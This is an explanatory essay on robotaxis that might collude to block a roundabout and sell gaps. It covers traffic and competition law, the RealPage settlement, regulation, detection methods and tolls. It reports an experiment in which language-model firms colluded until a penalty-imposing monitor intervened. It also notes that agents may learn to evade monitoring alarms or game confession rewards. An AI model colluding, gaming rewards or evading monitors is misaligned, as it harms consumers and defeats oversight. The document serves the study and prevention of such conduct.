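Police can act against cars that block a roundabout without proving that a cartel exists, because traffic law punishes the obstruction itself. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids driving slowly enough to block the normal movement of traffic, unless safety, a steep road or another law requires the low speed. In England, it is an offence to wilfully obstruct free passage along a highway without lawful authority or excuse. A profit motive doesn't change the offence, because other drivers lose the same amount of time whatever the reason for the obstruction.

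The circling cars would still be a borderline case. They drive at normal speed and have priority at every entry, so none of them clearly breaks the Californian rule. They block an entry only by acting together. The English offence is broader and might apply. German law comes closest to covering them, because it bans pointless driving back and forth in built-up areas when this bothers other people.

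It is also less clear who should be held responsible for a driverless car. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article by Smith and Wansley, mentions a robotaxi that made an illegal U-turn at a sobriety checkpoint. It points out that all of a company's robotaxis run copies of the same system, so in a sense they have the same driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. If cars from three manufacturers were circling a roundabout, the police would have to send each manufacturer a separate notice, even though each car was driving normally.

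### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The equivalent EU rule, Article 101, covers agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. Both laws allow a company to watch its rivals and adapt to them. The US Supreme Court decided in 2007 that a lawsuit can't go ahead if it alleges only parallel behaviour. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1993 that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

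One reason for this caution is that a ban on tacit collusion would be hard to obey. A petrol station can't avoid seeing the price across the road, and a court that forbade it to react would have to tell it what to charge. Similarly, if each car on the roundabout avoids undercutting the others only because it predicts that they would respond, a court would find no meeting or message to prohibit.

If the cars sent one another a proposed fee, they would at least be communicating, but it is less clear whether messages between programs amount to an agreement between their owners. *Institutional AI* notes that legal scholars describe algorithms both as tools people use to coordinate and as coordinators themselves, which blurs the line between parallel conduct and agreement.

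### One fleet, one supplier or separate systems

If one company owned all three cars, Section 1 wouldn't apply, because a company can't conspire with itself. The question would be whether it had abused its market power. US law lets a monopolist charge a high price but forbids it to gain or keep its monopoly by improper means. Under EU law, a dominant company can commit an abuse by charging an unfair price.

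A single dominant fleet is the most realistic of the ownership cases. Smith and Wansley report that Waymo had 22% of the market for app-booked rides within San Francisco in late 2025. One of them was in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because the Waymo beside it didn't make room, with more Waymos ahead and behind. The incident shows that one fleet can surround a car, though it isn't evidence of a strategy.

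Separate owners might instead buy software from the same supplier. The closest legal precedent is the case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords and had features that limited price cuts. The lawsuit relied on both Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 2, which covers monopolies (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

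Under the terms the Justice Department announced, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when calculating rents. It may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

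Similar terms would stop a supplier of driving software from telling one owner's cars what drivers had just paid another owner's cars, and from learning how much drivers at a particular roundabout are willing to pay. But a car can detect the queue with its own sensors, and three copies of a program could calculate the same fee from it without any private data. AAI (2026), an American group that campaigns for competition, raised a related doubt about the settlement when it asked how limits on data would prevent RealPage from recommending above-market prices to its customers.

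The settlement does not show how a court would rule. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties agreed without a trial and that RealPage admitted nothing. Customers of such software can also be sued. The heading of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) lists seven property companies as defendants alongside RealPage. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that, in a separate case, renters won settlements of about $360 million from dozens of landlords, with final approval in October 2026. Robotaxi owners who adopted a shared fee-setting program would therefore take a legal risk themselves.

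California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, also regulates shared pricing software. It covers any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Unlike the RealPage terms, it covers public data as well as private. The law bans using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour.

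In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that had sent the many travel agencies using it a message announcing a cap on discounts. It held that a court may presume that an agency which knew of the message took part in the collusion, unless the agency publicly distanced itself or had other evidence to the contrary. A robotaxi owner who read in an update notice that the cars would now charge 33 cents for a gap, and said nothing, could be in a similar position.

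The law is weakest against separate systems that have each learned to keep the fee high. If the systems share no supplier or data and exchange no messages, there may be no agreement or concerted practice. The authorities would then have to rely on traffic law or rules for robotaxi companies.

### Proposed rules for robotaxi companies

Smith and Wansley want regulators to protect passengers before any company becomes dominant. Their plan would let any company enter the market with as many cars as it liked, let subscribers cancel at any time for a partial refund, and make it easy to compare competing services in one app. Companies would report every fare to a regulator and could not base fares on a passenger's past choices. If a monopolist raised its fares anyway, the regulator could threaten to set them.

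The ban on personal pricing is the most relevant to a roundabout. Smith and Wansley compare a passenger without a car to a farmer whose crop will rot unless the only railway carries it. A railway that knows this can charge almost the crop's full value. A driver at the front of a single-lane queue is in a similar position for a minute or two, and a fee based on how long she had waited before paying in the past would exploit that position. Their proposal covers robotaxi fares, so a regulator would have to extend it to fees that cars charge other drivers.

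Reporting every fare could help a cartel because, as Stigler argued, accurate price information makes secret discounts easier to detect. Smith and Wansley accept this but doubt that it matters much, because companies could collude through their algorithms anyway. European regulators have been more cautious. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publicly announcing future price rises.

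A regulator could collect fares immediately but publish only averages, months later. This would keep cartel members from using the data to check on one another. But it would also remove one of the benefits that Smith and Wansley expect from publication, which is that new companies could see exactly which fares they had to beat.

### What monitoring could detect

The easiest sign of a circling cartel to detect is the number of laps each car makes. A driver passing through leaves within one lap, or two if she misses her exit, while a car that circles the 90-metre ring for an hour completes 280 laps.

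Suppose 20 cars a day circle the roundabout three or more times for innocent reasons, each for about a minute at a random time. A camera that flagged every one would raise 20 false alarms a day. If it flagged cars only when three were circling like this at once, it would raise fewer than one false alarm a year. In practice, innocent laps also come in clusters, since a closed exit road could send dozens of cars round again.

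The spacing between cars is another clue. When cars arrive at random, the standard deviation of the gaps between them equals the average gap. On a ring controlled by a cartel, most gaps would be almost identical. But cars with the same cruise-control settings might produce equally regular gaps without trying to keep other cars out.

Investigators could also compare waiting times. If members entered within 5 seconds and outsiders at the same entry waited a minute, the difference would be suspicious. But automated cars might enter sooner because they judge gaps more precisely, and regular users of a roundabout may accept shorter gaps than visitors.

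Payment records would provide the strongest evidence that someone was selling gaps. Suppose drivers at the southern entry make a payment every 24 seconds on average, and usable gaps appear there equally often. If the two were unrelated, a gap would open within five seconds after a given payment about 19% of the time. Ten such matches in a row would be almost impossible by chance. But these matches wouldn't show whether the sellers had closed the entry in the first place.

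Robotaxis could supply much of this evidence. According to Smith and Wansley, an automated driving system can record the vehicles it detects and the commands it sends. These records would show a car slowing down after a payment. The companies generally decide what to keep, so a regulator would need to set a minimum storage period. California already requires robotaxi companies to report where each ride starts and ends, and how far the car drove empty beforehand. Empty driving alone is weak evidence, since Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive without a passenger more than 40% of the time.

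Monitoring reduces privacy. Smith and Wansley warn that automated cars could create pervasive surveillance, because their sensors record everyone they pass and police have already obtained footage from robotaxi companies. A record of payments at roundabouts would also show who was in a hurry, where and when. To limit the intrusion, a camera could give each car a temporary code and delete it when the car left, unless the car had completed several laps. Investigators could then ask for payment records only in suspicious cases.

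### Carrying anti-cartel tools over to software

Authorities have long fought cartels between companies. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods into five groups: penalties, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design and governance. They then suggest how each might work on AI agents, but acknowledge that most of these suggestions are untested.

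Penalties for software could include a lower reward during training, the loss of a communication channel or exclusion from the market. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers lost reward for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

It can be hard to work out which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. A developer could also release a slightly altered version of a banned program and claim it is new. This second problem should be smaller for cars than for purely digital agents, because a car keeps its number plate and owner after a software update.

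Encouraging companies to confess has worked well against cartels. In a European cartel of truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the scheme, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. But a program that has drifted into collusion through trial and error may contain nothing that corresponds to knowing about it, so a confession might have to come from the engineers who noticed the income from roundabouts.

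Banerjee proposes a version that needs no confession. An authority promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for lost revenue, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then rushes to be first, prices fall at once and the authority pays nothing. A city could make the same promise to the first robotaxi owner to open gaps for free. But agents could learn to take turns colluding and collecting the reward.

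Market designers try to prevent the conditions that collusion needs. For example, they might have agents interact under changing identities or delay the information agents receive about one another. Some of these measures would be dangerous on a road. A car that received its neighbours' positions late might hit one of them, so a delay could apply to fee data but not to safety messages.

Idowu and colleagues suggest separating the people who monitor a system from those who profit from it, and testing the system in simulation before releasing it gradually. For robotaxis, the simulation would have to include drivers who can pay.

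Telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation is difficult under all five approaches. A rule against cars coordinating their spacing would stop a cartel, but it would also stop cars from platooning or cooperating to let someone merge. Monitoring needs a baseline of normal behaviour, and agents may learn to avoid whatever triggers an alarm. On a roundabout, the capacity formula can serve as a baseline, but its typical error is about 190 cars an hour, so a cartel that keeps its effect smaller than that could go undetected.

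### An experiment with warnings, fines and suspensions

*Institutional AI* tested whether enforcement works better than telling agents not to collude. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models each decided how much of two products to make. The price fell as their total output rose. Each firm saw the results of the last 30 rounds and could write itself notes for later rounds, but the firms couldn't message each other. They typically colluded by each taking over one product.

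The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a separate program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns and imposed penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. It could earn credits towards lower penalties by returning to normal behaviour.

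Each condition had 90 runs, with three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
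| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it than without it. Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. At least one firm received a penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, so the penalties did more to limit collusion than to deter it from the start.

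The fall in the scores probably overstates the benefit. The score measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and the same two measures determined which firms the monitoring program punished. A firm could lower its score by making a little more of the second product while still keeping total output low. Profits, a more independent check, fell by 16%, but some of that may be the fines themselves.

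Mixing models from different companies didn't reduce collusion. With no rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the identical pairs 2.98. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which diversity did reduce collusion among language models. Because these findings conflict, it would be unwise to rely on different makes of car to prevent a cartel.

The paper also gives a simple condition for deterrence:

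p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty in a given period, and S is the cost of the penalty. In the three-car example, each member earns $36.67 an hour. If the authorities had a 5% chance of detecting the collusion in any hour, the penalty would have to be at least $733 to deter it. That is a modest sum for a robotaxi company, so the main difficulty would be detection.

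### Signals, priority and limits on laps

Some busy roundabouts have metering signals, which are traffic lights that hold back cars entering from one approach when a long queue forms on another. They wouldn't stop a circling cartel, because its cars are already past the light. To stop those cars, a signal would have to halt traffic on the ring itself.

In an example with assumed numbers, such signals give each of the four entries 20 clear seconds in every 80. Six waiting cars can enter in that time, or 270 an hour at each entry. A driver who arrives at a random moment waits an average of 22.5 seconds for the free opening. If her time is worth $20 an hour, avoiding that wait is worth 12.5 cents to her. Even if 600 drivers an hour each paid that much, the cartel would collect $75 an hour, less than the $90 an hour it costs to keep three cars circling. It could still profit by using three idle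 robotaxis that cost $5 an hour each.

Signals on the ring would also delay ordinary traffic even when there was no cartel. A 90-metre ring has only 22.5 metres between entries, so a few stopped cars could block an exit. Signals therefore suit larger roundabouts, which are already harder for a cartel to control.

The signal timetable should be fixed, because a coalition could send cars to queue on one road and trigger a signal that responds to traffic. Psarou and colleagues argued that fixed signals also rule out the route-switching clubs in their simulation. However, waits are longer whenever traffic differs from what the timetable was designed for, and a coalition could still learn the timetable and sell gaps between free openings. Fixed priority isn't enough by itself, because the yield rule at a roundabout is already fixed and gives the circling cars their power.

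A limit on laps addresses that power more directly. If a car had to leave after two laps, it could stay on the 90-metre ring for only about 26 seconds. If it then needed a minute to turn round and come back, the coalition would need ten cars to keep three on the ring. At $30 an hour each, they would cost $300, more than the $200 in fees. At $5 an hour, they would cost $50 and the cartel would still be profitable. If the limit also kept each car away for ten minutes, the coalition would need about 73 cars, which would cost $365 an hour even at the lower rate.

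A lap limit would resemble the rules American towns have used against "cruising", which make it an offence to drive past the same point too often within a few hours. It would occasionally punish a lost driver, and it would also stop a car outside the cartel from circling slowly to let others in. Cartel members might evade it by taking turns or swapping number plates. A city could make the limit a condition of operating robotaxis and require companies to build it into their software.

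### Payments, tolls and karma credits

A ban on private payments for right of way would remove the cartel's income without changing the road. It would also prevent fair trades, such as a car on an ordinary trip giving up its turn to someone in a hurry. Companies could try to get round the ban by selling a monthly "smooth travel" subscription and opening gaps only for subscribers. Regulators would then have to examine who gets through as well as who pays. A less restrictive rule would allow payments only to a public operator, as in the junction auctions described earlier, so that a blocking car would earn nothing.

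Public tolls could instead make circling too expensive, but many existing charges are poorly designed for this. San Francisco taxes app-booked rides at a percentage of the fare, so a car circling empty owes nothing. A tax of two cents a mile would cost each circling car about 31 cents an hour. To cancel an hourly profit of $36.67 per car, the tax would have to be about $2.34 a mile. Smith and Wansley also recommend market-rate parking charges, but on their own these would give empty cars another reason to keep moving.

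A toll for each entry that a car passes would work better. A circling car passes 1,120 entries an hour, so a toll of 3.3 cents would cancel its profit. A driver going straight across would pay 3.3 cents and one turning left would pay 6.6. Neither would pay anything if the first two passes on each trip were free. For idle robotaxis that cost $5 an hour, the toll would have to be 5.5 cents. The cartel couldn't pass the toll on to drivers if they were already paying as much as avoiding the wait was worth to them.

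The helpful outsider who circles to open gaps would also have to pay the toll. Cars might leave and re-enter to claim more free passes, so the system would have to count each car's passes by the hour. Another problem is that the city could set the toll just low enough for circling to continue, then keep most of the proceeds.

Karma credits let people trade turns without money. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed credits that drivers earn by giving way and spend when they are in a hurry. Nobody can buy the credits, so richer drivers have no advantage. Elokda and colleagues developed the theory further in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*.

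Suppose two drivers with ten credits each meet at a junction. One is late and bids three, and the other bids one. The late driver goes first and pays the other driver three credits, leaving her with seven and him with 13. He can use the extra credits when he is in a hurry.

In this version, however, a circling car would still profit from blocking the entry, because it would collect credits from every driver it let in. Its owner could earn money from the credits by spending them on faster trips for paying passengers. Another version divides each payment equally among all users. With 1,000 users, a blocking car would receive a thousandth of each payment, too little to justify circling.

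Sharing the credits also gives drivers less reason to yield, since a driver who yields receives no more than anyone else. Visitors would need a starting balance, which a fleet could exploit by registering many cars. Giving credits to people instead of vehicles would make this harder, but the system would have to identify who was in each car.
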